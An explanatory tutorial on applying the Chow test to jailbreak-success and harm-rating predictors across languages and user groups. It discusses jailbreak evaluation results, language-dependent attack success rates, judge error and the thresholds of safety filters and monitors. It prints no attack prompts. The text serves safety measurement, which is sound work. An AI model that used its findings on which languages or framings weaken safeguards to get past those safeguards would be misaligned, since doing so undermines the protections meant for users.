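# Testing whether a predictor of jailbreak success or harm ratings holds across user groups

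## What it means for a predictor to carry over to another group

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI model give an answer it would normally refuse to give. Safety teams run many such prompts against a model and count the harmful answers. Some also fit a regression that predicts harm from properties of the prompt, such as its length, topic or attack category. The prompts and the judgments of harm usually come from one population, often English speakers. A company that later offers the model in Brazil or India may want to know whether the regression still holds there. It holds if the two groups share the same regression coefficients, and the standard test for this is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960.

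### Success rates, judges and harm ratings

The usual outcome is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer from the model. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, computed it for eight open-weight models. They sent the models 264 hazardous requests in plain form, then again after transforming them with known jailbreak techniques. Harmful answers made up 11.08% of responses to the plain requests and 18.65% of responses to the transformed ones. The second figure is the attack success rate, but much of it would have been there without any attack.

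The judge is the person or model that decides which answers count as harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a judge as a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. They distinguish the judge from the true criterion of success, which it often approximates poorly. They treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability over a wider distribution of prompts, so it depends on both the particular prompts the team used and the judge's errors.

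Studies define the predicted outcome differently. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because one study counts any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, while another requires the answer to fulfil the hazardous aim. Judges also disagree about the same material. In the validation reported in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one human annotator marked 161 prompt–answer pairs as harmful, a second marked 103, and a model judge marked 163.

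That dataset also illustrates why harm has to be measured in the model's answer. It covers 6,000 prompts and seven models. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 509 of them got a harmful answer from at least one model, and only 18 got one from all seven. Success therefore depends heavily on the model, so a comparison between user groups has to use the same model for each group.

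A harm rating replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) asked annotators to score answers from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). This scale separates a mildly bad answer from a dangerous one, but it also gives raters more room to disagree.

### Intercepts and slopes

The simplest predictor has one feature:

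y = α + βx + ε

Here y is the outcome, x is the feature, and ε is the part of the outcome that the feature doesn't explain. The intercept α is the predicted outcome when x is zero, and the slope β is the change in the predicted outcome when x rises by one unit. Suppose x equals 1 for prompts that use role-play, a common type of attack, and 0 for all others. If 10% of the prompts without role-play succeed and 30% of those with it do, the intercept is 10% and the slope is 20 percentage points.

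A predictor with several features has a slope for each. For example, the slope for length is the change in the predicted success rate for every extra hundred words among prompts that are alike in the other features. Software fits the regression by finding the coefficients, including the slopes, that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed outcomes. The slopes describe a pattern in the data, so a slope of 20 points for role-play does not establish that adding role-play to a given prompt would raise its chance of success by 20 points.

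For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually use logistic regression, which sets the same sum equal to the log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of success. Van Doren and Ford, for example, fitted a logistic regression of jailbreak success on the model, the input format, the attack category, the harm scenario and the way of combining text with images. They also included an interaction between model and format and a random intercept for each prompt and each participant.

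### What a predictor is for

One use of a predictor is choosing which prompts to test. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 prompts five times each on a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 4,923 of them produced no harmful answers. It ranked those 4,923 by a risk score computed from their wording and meaning, then checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 answers per prompt, in which 790 of them failed at least once. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the 790, compared with an average of 10% for a random tenth. The score came from an ensemble of decision trees. With logistic regression on the same features, the top tenth contained about 16%.

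Developers also want to forecast how much harm will occur once a model is in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a given harmful behaviour, then extrapolated from the riskiest queries to far larger numbers of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

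In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get closer to real use by taking the openings of past conversations and having a new model write the next answer. According to The Decoder, the test covered four models and roughly 1.3 million conversations, and for one of the models the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at any usage data. Neither project regresses harm on prompt features, but a regression used as a forecast must also predict the right level of harm for the people who will use the model.

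The third use is filtering. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that converts each prompt into a harm probability between 0 and 1 and blocks the prompt when the probability passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.03 blocks more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Developers set the threshold using a particular collection of text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters for Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers set it so that the filters refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The same threshold can flag a different share of prompts in another collection. The monitors in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) flagged 1% of a set of benign WildChat requests, but at the same thresholds they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of requests from LMSYS, a different public collection.

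### Four populations behind the word "group"

Two groups may differ in the language or dialect of the prompts, in the people who write them, or in the people who rate the answers. These differences are easy to conflate, for example by fitting a regression with a single group indicator.

For *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) wrote 108 unethical workplace requests in Portuguese and had a language model translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. This design isolates language well because the scenarios stay the same. However, it provides little evidence about Hindi speakers, because no Hindi speaker wrote the prompts, and people in India may ask for different things or phrase them differently.

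Dialect varies within a language and is distinct from the speaker's identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares prompts whose instructions are in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English with prompts in which the user states an identity. Dialect and stated identity affected refusals differently, so a variable that coded both kinds of prompt as the same group would combine two effects in one coefficient.

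Prompt writers also form a population, and a predictor that works for one group of writers may not work for another. The 26 people who wrote prompts for Van Doren and Ford were experienced red teamers, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and all of them wrote in US English. Ordinary users in the same country share that language but probably not the testers' range of techniques. Role-play accounted for 254 of the 726 prompts and is probably less common in ordinary traffic. A forecast can still hold when the writers change. When OpenAI repeated its simulation with WildChat conversations in place of recent conversations from its own users, the predicted failure rates were still surprisingly close to the real ones.

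Van Doren and Ford used a further 17 annotators to score the answers and did not let participants score answers to their own prompts. If a different panel scored the same answers, the prompts' features would stay the same and only the outcome y would change. The slopes could still change, for instance if the new panel considered disinformation more serious but agreed with the old one about everything else.

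In practice the four often change together. If users in Delhi write a test set in Hindi and annotators in Delhi rate it, the set differs from an American one in language, writers and raters at once. A difference in coefficients between the two sets would be real, but a researcher could not attribute it to any one of the three from the data alone.

### Equal rates and equal coefficients

Comparing the overall success rate in the two groups is the most natural check on a predictor, but an unreliable one. The rates can match when the predictor is badly wrong, and they can differ when most of the predictor is sound. The table gives three invented groups, each with role-play in half of its prompts.

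| Group | Success without role-play (intercept) | Success with role-play | Slope of role-play | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | +20 points | 20% |
| B | 30% | 10% | −20 points | 20% |
| C | 30% | 50% | +20 points | 40% |

Groups A and B have the same overall success rate but opposite slopes. A team that fitted its predictor on A and applied it to B would correctly forecast an average success rate of 20%, but its forecasts would be off by 20 percentage points both for prompts with role-play and for prompts without it. If the team used the predictor to choose prompts for further testing, it would choose the half less likely to succeed in B. Pooling the two groups would hide the effect of role-play in both, because prompts in the combined data succeed 20% of the time with or without it, which makes the fitted slope zero.

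A and C show the opposite pattern. Their overall rates are 20% and 40%, but role-play adds 20 points in each group. The slopes are equal in percentage points, though not in log-odds. The predictor from A ranks C's prompts correctly, so it remains useful for choosing what to test. But its forecasts for C are all 20 points too low, and a filter with a threshold set on A would let through prompts from C that are as dangerous as the ones it blocks from A. Adding 20 points to the intercept corrects both the forecasts and the filter, whereas no change to the intercept can correct the predictor for B.

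### The null hypothesis

For k features, the regressions in the reference group and the new group are:

Reference group: y = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + ε

New group: y = α′ + β₁′x₁ + … + βₖ′xₖ + ε

The null hypothesis of the Chow test is that every coefficient is the same in both groups:

H₀: α = α′, β₁ = β₁′, …, βₖ = βₖ′

Under the null hypothesis, a prompt with given features has the same expected outcome whichever group it comes from. The alternative is that at least one coefficient differs, and the test compares the fit of one shared regression with the fit of two separate ones. The null is strict because it requires the intercepts to match as well as the slopes. Both B and C violate it with respect to A, though only B has a different slope. A team that only needs to rank prompts could reasonably test the slopes alone and let the intercepts differ.

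### A changed mix and a changed relationship

The null does not constrain how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose group D has the same coefficients as A, with a 10% success rate without role-play and 30% with it, but its members use role-play in 90% of their prompts, compared with half in A. D's overall success rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%, which is 8 points above A's. The predictor from A is still exactly right for D, and it forecasts 28% when given D's prompts.

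With one feature, the difference between the overall rates of two groups splits into two parts. If m is the share of role-play prompts in the reference group and m′ the share in the new one, then

difference in rates = β(m′ − m) + [(α′ − α) + (β′ − β)m′]

The first term is the effect of the changed mix, and the bracket is the effect of the changed relationship between prompt and harm. For D, the first term is 20 × 0.4 = 8 points and the bracket is zero. For B, the first term is zero and the bracket is 20 − 40 × 0.5 = 0. B's bracket is zero even though its relationship between prompt and harm is the reverse of A's, because the two changes in that relationship happen to cancel in the average.

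A team can correct a forecast for a changed mix of prompts by applying the old coefficients to the features of the new group's prompts. Correcting for a changed relationship between features and outcomes takes more work, because the team also needs answers to those prompts and new judgments of harm.

Broadwater and Broadwater report a case in which the relationship changed but the mix barely did, although their two groups are models, not users. They gave both models the same prompts and ranked the apparently safe ones by length. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the longest tenth contained 0.82 times as many hidden failures as would be expected in a random tenth. For Gemma 3n E4B, it contained 1.64 times as many. Greater length predicted more hidden failures for Gemma and, if anything, slightly fewer for Qwen.

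In real data, a change in the mix of prompts can be hard to distinguish from a change in the relationship between predictor and outcome. For example, the new group may produce a kind of prompt that the reference group never did. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a prompt so rare that a test set of a million would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in actual use would contain about a hundred. Such gaps make forecasts of the worst failures too low. Strictly speaking, the mix has changed, but a regression cannot estimate a coefficient for a feature that was always zero in the reference group's data.

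An unmeasured feature can also make coefficients differ between groups. Suppose that, in every group, elaborate role-play prompts succeed 50% of the time and crude ones succeed 10% of the time. Group A uses the two equally, which gives its 30% success rate with role-play. A new group that uses only the crude form would have a 10% success rate both with and without role-play. Its slope would be zero, compared with +20 percentage points in A, and with enough data the Chow test would reject equal coefficients. If the regression included the form of role-play, the coefficients would be the same in both groups, although the mix of forms would still differ. Whether a predictor carries over therefore depends on which features it includes as well as on the groups.

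## Making prompts, features and harm labels comparable between groups

A Chow test can reject equal coefficients because the model behaves differently for two groups, or because a team prepared the two datasets differently. If the Hindi prompts are bad translations, or the judge misses more harm in Hindi than in English, the coefficients will differ even when the model treats both languages alike. The test result does not show which cause is responsible, so the team has to deal with differences in preparation when it designs the datasets.

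### Translated prompts and native prompts

The simplest design is to translate the same set of prompts for every group, as in *Lumen-bench*, so that each prompt has a counterpart with the same topic, aim and attack category. But translated sets cover only the harms in their source, which is usually English. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead draws on local institutions, platforms and laws to define 25 harm subcategories for each country.

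Prompts that local people write are closer to what a deployed model will receive, but they differ between groups in content as well as language. A regression can adjust for differences in content only to the extent that its features measure them.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of language and setting using 670 prompts about national security and public safety. Each prompt has four versions, in English or Korean and with American or Korean institutions and places. Comparing versions that differ only in language or only in setting isolates each effect, and comparing all four shows whether the effects interact. The Korean-language versions generally drew less harmful content, and in some models the Korean setting partly offset this. Translating the prompts without changing the setting would have measured only the effect of language, while comparing the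 English originals with fully Korean prompts would have combined the two effects.

The design depends on the substituted references being comparable. Native speakers replaced American references with Korean ones, such as Groom Lake with the Anheung Test Site, and translated the result back into English as a check. Even so, a model may know less about the Korean site. The effect of local content also varies between studies. In *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, culturally grounded prompts exposed more failures than direct translations. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), localized prompts exposed failures that translations missed, but the researchers used them to broaden coverage and did not consider them a stronger attack.

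Attack wording may also lose its effect when translated. When Lee and colleagues removed it and made the harmful requests directly, closed models' responses were still slightly less harmful in Korean than in English, but open models' responses were more harmful in Korean. Korean had therefore seemed safer partly because the attacks worked better in English. In a predictor with attack category as a feature, this would appear as a smaller slope in Korean.

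Even a perfect translation can change whether a request is harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages by government AI safety institutes. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt meant to test copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

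### Errors in translation

A garbled prompt often gets an off-target answer, which a judge that scores only harm counts as safe. In *TukaBench*, switching from English to African languages mainly raised the share of off-target answers, while the attack success rate rose in some models and stayed level or fell in others. Recording off-target answers as a separate outcome at least lets a team see when a low harm rate comes from the model misunderstanding prompts.

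*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compared machine translation with human testers in multi-turn conversations. In the automatic runs, a program sent a fixed series of messages translated by Google Translate. In the human runs, native speakers corrected the first message and then continued the conversation, adapting to the model's replies. Harmful-answer rates were 59.84% in the automatic runs and 75.82% in the human runs.

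| Language | Automatic | Human testers | Change in points | Range between testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.32 | 79.49–93.75% |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.04 | 86.67–91.03% |
| Kiswahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | +0.99 | one tester |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.65 | 29.17–78.79% |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.31 | 36.67–74.07% |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation lowered the success rates in the automatic evaluation. The English results weaken that conclusion, because the English rate also rose by 15 points with human testers, although English prompts needed no translation. If poor translation had caused the gaps between languages, using native speakers should have narrowed them, but the gap between English and isiZulu grew from 24 points to 26, and the gap between English and isiXhosa grew from 27 to 30. The human testers also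 classified their own conversations, while the automatic evaluation relied on translations back into English. The overall 16-point difference therefore combines the effects of better wording, a more flexible attacker and different labeling.

The spread between testers is more useful for designing a comparison. Three isiZulu speakers given the same instructions had success rates from 29% to 79%. A team that tested with only one of them would have attributed the effects of that person's skill and style to the language.

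Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that translation mattered much less. They collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to the same 315 prompts in ten languages. For each prompt in each language, they estimated how much harder it was for a model to respond safely than the prompt's difficulty in English, the language's overall difficulty and the model's general safety would predict. Psychometricians call such a gap differential item functioning, which occurs when equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering a test question correctly. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, though severe mistranslations produced some of the extreme ones.

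Zhang and colleagues put the languages on one scale by using as anchors the 40 prompts whose behavior differed least between English and the other languages. Anchors help find individual bad translations, but not a slight error shared by every prompt in a language, because the model includes that error in the language's overall difficulty.

Randomly dividing each language's prompts among at least two translators is a sensible precaution, because the team can then estimate how much the choice of translator affects the results. Discarding doubtful translations is riskier, because the conversations that translate well may not be typical of the rest. Marx and Dunaiski kept only 55 of 537 conversations after scoring their translations.

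### Features that change meaning between languages

Attack category and topic are easy to compare between groups when prompts are matched, because a coder assigns them once for all versions. Features that software computes from the text are less reliable.

Prompt length in tokens may not be comparable between languages. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they split some scripts into many more pieces than others. *TukaBench* cites evidence of such splitting for Ge'ez, the script of Amharic. Suppose the same text takes twice as many tokens in Amharic as in English, and the success rate in English rises by 2 points per 100 tokens. If content affects success equally in both languages, the Amharic slope will be 1 point per 100 tokens. With enough data, a Chow test would reject equal slopes, although only the unit of measurement differs.

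More generally, suppose the predictor is y = α + βx and the software in the new language reports z = a + bx in place of x. Substituting for x gives

y = (α − βa/b) + (β/b)z

so both the intercept and the slope change. With matched prompts, a team can estimate a and b by regressing the feature's value in the new language on its value in English, and then convert z back to the English scale. Standardizing the feature within each language is quicker, but it also removes real differences, for example if one group simply writes longer prompts.

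Script can also affect the outcome directly. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) rewrote prompts in South Asian languages in Latin letters, as many speakers do when typing. In the tests where models had to state in a fixed format whether they refused, the jailbreak success rate fell from 75.5% to 41.6%. Most of these "successes" were failures to refuse harmless tasks presented with attack wording, so the figures do not measure harm. The drop is still a reason to record script as a feature.

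Toxicity-scoring software may also make different errors in different languages. In *SITO* (2026), a commercial text-safety service flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts and 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian ones. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a flag is weaker evidence of toxicity in Ukrainian, and its slope as a predictor of jailbreak success or harm ratings will tend to be smaller there. To check this, the team can have native speakers label a sample of prompts in each language without seeing the scores, then compare the scores' errors between languages.

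Politeness needs the same check. Counting words like "please" captures some politeness in English but misses much of it in Japanese, which also expresses politeness through verb endings. Ratings by native speakers are a better measure, provided the raters for each language also agree on a shared set of examples.

### How judge error changes the slopes

Errors in the harm labels distort the comparison even when the prompts and features match perfectly. Let p be the true share of harmful answers among prompts with given features. Suppose the judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. It flags sp + f(1 − p) of all answers, so

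observed rate = f + (s − f)p

If the true rate follows the regression p = α + βx, then

observed rate = [f + (s − f)α] + (s − f)βx

Every slope is multiplied by s − f, and the intercept changes too. If a judge has s = 0.95 and f = 0.05 in one language, and s = 0.70 and f = 0.10 in another, the factors are 0.90 and 0.60, so a true slope of 0.20 appears as 0.18 in the first language and 0.12 in the second. The table applies this to true success rates of 10% without role-play and 30% with it.

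| | True rate | Observed, first language | Observed, second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without role-play | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| With role-play | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| Slope | 20 points | 18 points | 12 points |

The second language seems more dangerous without role-play and less dangerous with it, yet the model behaves identically in both languages. With enough data, a Chow test would reject the hypothesis that the two languages have equal coefficients. Judge error can also hide a real difference. If the true rates in the second language were 6.7% and 36.7%, the measured rates would be 14% and 32%, the same as in the first language, even though the true slope would be 30 points in the second language and 20 in the first.

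This derivation assumes that s and f are the same for all prompts within a language, which is often doubtful. In the joint test by Vij and colleagues, the judge and human annotators disagreed most on jailbreaks in every non-English language where the institutes tested them. In English, they disagreed most on privacy. Suppose that s falls from 0.95 to 0.70 for role-play prompts only, with f at 0.05. The observed rates become 14% and 24.5%, so the slope is 10.5 points instead of 18. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes roughly random label errors, which mainly shrink coefficients, from systematically correlated errors, which make the estimates inconsistent, so more data won't fix them.

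### Measurements of judges in different languages

Good estimates of s and f by language are scarce. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of natural-language-processing research, found 650 papers on model judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many relied on a single judge, and human validation was often inadequate.

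In one of the broader comparisons, Vij and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was at most 5% in the other four languages, including English. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, an error that lowers s.

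A disagreement rate alone is not enough to calculate s and f. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a check of 400 judgments on South Asian languages found 33 missed harms and 15 false flags. With those counts, s would be 67% if 100 of the answers were harmful and 84% if 200 were. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) usefully recommends that developers publish error rates in both directions for each language variety.

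Some of the measured gaps between languages are large. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), one judge matched human labels on all 50 Korean answers but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. A second judge matched them on 88% of the Korean answers and 64% of the Swahili ones. The human annotators read every answer in Korean translation, so some of the Swahili disagreement may come from the translation. The 70% figure also has a margin of error of about 13 points because it is based on only 50 answers.

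Incoherent answers also cause judges to disagree. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), one judge labeled 9 English answers unsafe and the other labeled 8, and neither labeled any invalid. In Javanese, the first judge labeled 33 answers unsafe and 139 invalid, while the second labeled 46 unsafe and 111 invalid.

Other results are more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human evaluators on 93% to 97% of 300 answers, but there were only 30 answers per language, and native speakers read the answers only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) had people check the judge that decided whether an attack had achieved its aim. The judge identified 94% of the successful attacks, and 99% of the attacks it marked as successful really were.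 These figures pool 260 samples from seven languages, so a weak result in one language could easily go unnoticed.

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires no human labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on the same answers in English and five other languages. For advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, one judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09. It gave nearly every answer the same verdict, so most verdicts would have matched by chance. For violence and other overt harms, the six judges' alphas for safety ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. A judge can also be consistently wrong, so a high alpha does not establish that s is high.

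### Correcting the labels with a human-labeled sample

If a team knows s and f, it can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f)/(s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates s and f from answers labeled by both people and the judge, and includes the uncertainty of these estimates in the confidence interval. In the example above, dividing the slopes 0.18 and 0.12 by 0.90 and 0.60 restores 0.20 in both languages. The division also multiplies random error, by about 1.7 in the second language, even if s and f are known exactly.

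Each language needs its own human-labeled sample. If the team used the first language's figures for both, the corrected slopes would be 0.20 and 0.13, and the false difference would remain. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing error rates can even make a comparison worse, using two models instead of two languages. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other on biology questions. By one judge's raw scores, it was 12.7 points less accurate, and correcting those scores with shared error rates increased the gap to 33 points. For this judge, s − f was about 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and the difference between them, all with confidence intervals, and the same advice applies to languages.

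*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a second method, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require estimating s and f. It subtracts the judge's average error in the human-labeled sample from the judge's overall rate. If the judge flags 28% of all answers, but in the sample flags 2 percentage points fewer than people do, the corrected rate is 30%.

A Chow test needs corrected regression coefficients as well as corrected rates. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) replaces each outcome with a corrected one. The method starts from a model's prediction of the human label; in the simplest case, this is the judge's own label:

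corrected outcome = judge's label + (R/π)(human label − judge's label)

Here R is 1 if a person labeled the answer and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the team selected the answer for human labeling. Suppose π is 0.1 and the judge flags a harmless answer. The corrected outcome is 1 if nobody labels the answer and 1 − 10 = −9 if somebody does. The average over many random selections is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which matches the human label. The team then regresses these corrected outcomes on the features in each group. The corrected outcomes vary widely, so the regression needs standard errors that allow for unequal variance.

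This works even if the judge's errors depend on the features. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), it remains valid for arbitrarily biased labels as long as the selection probabilities are known and not close to zero. Replacing the judge's labels with human labels where they exist is not enough, because the judge's errors stay in the rest of the data.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests human labels for 5% to 10% of the data, which may be too few when harm is rare. With 5,000 answers per language, 5% is 250, and if a tenth of those are harmful, only 25 answers are available to estimate s. For a true s of 0.70, the margin of error would be about 18 points. Sampling flagged answers at a higher rate helps, as long as the team records the selection probabilities and also samples unflagged answers, which contain the missed harms.

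### One rater panel or several

These corrections align the judge's labels with the human labels, so any difference in strictness between human panels remains in the corrected coefficients.

A single panel applies the same standards to every language, but its members must read all the languages or work from translations. Native speakers are more likely to notice tone and local context. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid direct rejection, which would be impolite. A reader of a translation could miss such a refusal. Each institute in their study annotated one to three languages, so the panel largely changed with the language. They attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and non-English results to real differences in the answers, which leaves less than 20% for differences between evaluators.

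A compromise is to use a panel of native speakers for each language and have bilingual raters score a random sample of answers from both. Comparing the bilingual raters' scores with each panel's ratings of the same answers gives an estimate of how much stricter one panel is than the other. Several ratings of the same answer are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of ratings of different answers.

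## Running the Chow test step by step

According to Davidson's encyclopedia article *Chow Test*, Gregory Chow fitted a regression for US car demand to data for 1921 to 1953, then wanted to know whether it still explained the figures for 1954 to 1957, which it did. *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) covered any number of new observations, as well as tests of chosen subsets of the coefficients. Davidson says students found the paper hard to understand, and the test became widely used after Fisher (1970), in an expository note with the same title, presented all of its versions as F tests. The two sets of data can also come from different groups, such as men and women or rich and poor countries, which Davidson says may need different coefficients.

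### Comparing three regressions

Suppose a team has 200 prompts in English, the reference group, and 200 in Portuguese, the new group. It sends each prompt to the same model 20 times and records the harmful-output rate, the share of the 20 answers that are harmful. The predictor's features are the prompt's length in hundreds of words, whether it uses role-play and whether it concerns fraud. With the intercept, the predictor has four coefficients. All figures in this example are invented.

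The team fits the regression three times and adds up the squared differences between observed and predicted rates each time:

1. English prompts alone: S₁ = 12.0
2. Portuguese prompts alone: S₂ = 10.4
3. All 400 prompts, with one set of coefficients: S_pooled = 24.0

The two separate regressions have a combined sum of 22.4. They can never fit worse than the pooled regression, because they could always use its coefficients. Some improvement is therefore normal even when the groups are identical, and the test compares the actual improvement with what chance would produce:

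F = [(S_pooled − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n₁ + n₂ − 2k)]

Here k is the number of coefficients in each regression, including the intercept, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts in the two groups. For the example:

F = (1.6/4) / (22.4/392) = 0.400/0.0571 = 7.0

The denominator estimates the variance of the errors. A variance of 0.0571 means that a typical prediction misses by about 24 percentage points. If the groups shared their coefficients, the four extra coefficients would still fit some noise, each reducing the sum of squares by about 0.0571 on average, or 0.23 in total. The actual reduction of 1.6 is seven times as large.

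Under the null hypothesis, F follows an F distribution with k and n₁ + n₂ − 2k degrees of freedom, here 4 and 392. Values above 2.39 would occur 5% of the time, and values of 7.0 or more about twice in 100,000, so the team can reject the hypothesis that the coefficients are equal.

These probabilities depend on several assumptions. Harm must be a linear function of the features within each group. The errors must be independent, follow a normal distribution and have the same variance in both groups. The team must have chosen the groups before looking for differences between them, and each group needs more prompts than the regression has coefficients. With 200 prompts per group, moderate departures from normality matter little. Independence fails if the Portuguese prompts are translations of the English ones, and equal variance is doubtful for rates, which vary less near 0% and 100%. Logistic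 regression is better for single yes-or-no answers.

### The same test from one regression

The team can get the same F from a single regression on all 400 prompts. Let g be 0 for English prompts and 1 for Portuguese ones, and add g and its product with every feature:

y = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + δ₀g + δ₁gx₁ + δ₂gx₂ + δ₃gx₃ + ε

For English prompts, every term with g is zero, which leaves the intercept α and the slopes β. For Portuguese prompts, the intercept is α + δ₀ and the slopes are β₁ + δ₁, β₂ + δ₂ and β₃ + δ₃. Each δ is therefore the difference between the groups in one coefficient, and the null hypothesis becomes

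H₀: δ₀ = δ₁ = δ₂ = δ₃ = 0

Because each group has its own intercept and slopes, the fitted values are the same as in the separate regressions, and the sum of squared errors is again 22.4. Setting every δ to zero gives the pooled regression, whose sum of squared errors is 24.0. The F test that all four δs are zero is therefore the Chow test.

In *Computing the Chow statistic*, a help page for the statistics program Stata, Gould runs the test two ways on 180 simulated observations. The formula with three regressions and the single regression with interactions both give F(3,174) = 5.01, even though the two groups' errors have standard deviations of 2 and 8. Gould notes that both procedures assume equal variances, so the matching results don't show that the p-value is right.

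Gould's *Chow tests* attributes the formula with separate sums of squares mostly to the limits of early software, which made it hard to test coefficients against each other. Chow's method needed only statistics that programs commonly reported. Analysts now have little reason to prefer the older formula, since the single regression also lets them test any of the δs separately.

### Letting the intercepts differ

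An F of 7.0 is evidence that at least one of the four coefficients differs, but it doesn't show which. To find out whether the slopes differ, the team fits another regression that includes g but not the interaction terms. This gives each language its own intercept but the same slopes.

| Regression | Coefficients | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same intercept, same slopes | 4 | 24.0 |
| Separate intercepts, same slopes | 5 | 22.6 |
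| Separate intercepts, separate slopes | 8 | 22.4 |

The slopes-only test compares the last two rows:

F = [(22.6 − 22.4)/3] / (22.4/392) = 1.17

With 3 and 392 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.32, so the test gives no evidence that the slopes differ. Comparing the first two rows tests the intercepts, assuming equal slopes:

F = (24.0 − 22.6) / (22.6/395) = 24.5

The p-value is about one in a million. Separate intercepts account for 1.4 of the total improvement of 1.6. If both languages have the same mix of features, this 1.4 equals d² × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) = 100d², where d is the gap between the intercepts. That makes d about 0.12. If Portuguese has the higher intercept, the English predictor's forecasts for Portuguese prompts are about 12 percentage points too low, but the team has no evidence that it ranks those prompts wrongly.

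Earnings data in *Dummy variables*, a chapter of an econometrics study guide (Dougherty, 2016), show the same pattern. The regressions predict the logarithm of hourly earnings from schooling and work experience for 1,774 men and 1,468 women. The sum of squared errors is 714.6 when men and women share all coefficients, 672.8 with separate intercepts, and 672.5 with separate intercepts and slopes. These figures give an F of about 68 for all three coefficients and an F below 1 for the two slopes.

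In the regression with interactions, however, none of the three differences is significant on its own. The indicator for men has a coefficient of 0.117 with a standard error of 0.108. Without the interactions, its coefficient is 0.234 with a standard error of 0.016. The indicator and its products with the features are so highly correlated, at 0.96, that the regression cannot separate their effects. An analyst who looked only at the individual p-values in the regression with interactions would have missed a very large difference between the groups.

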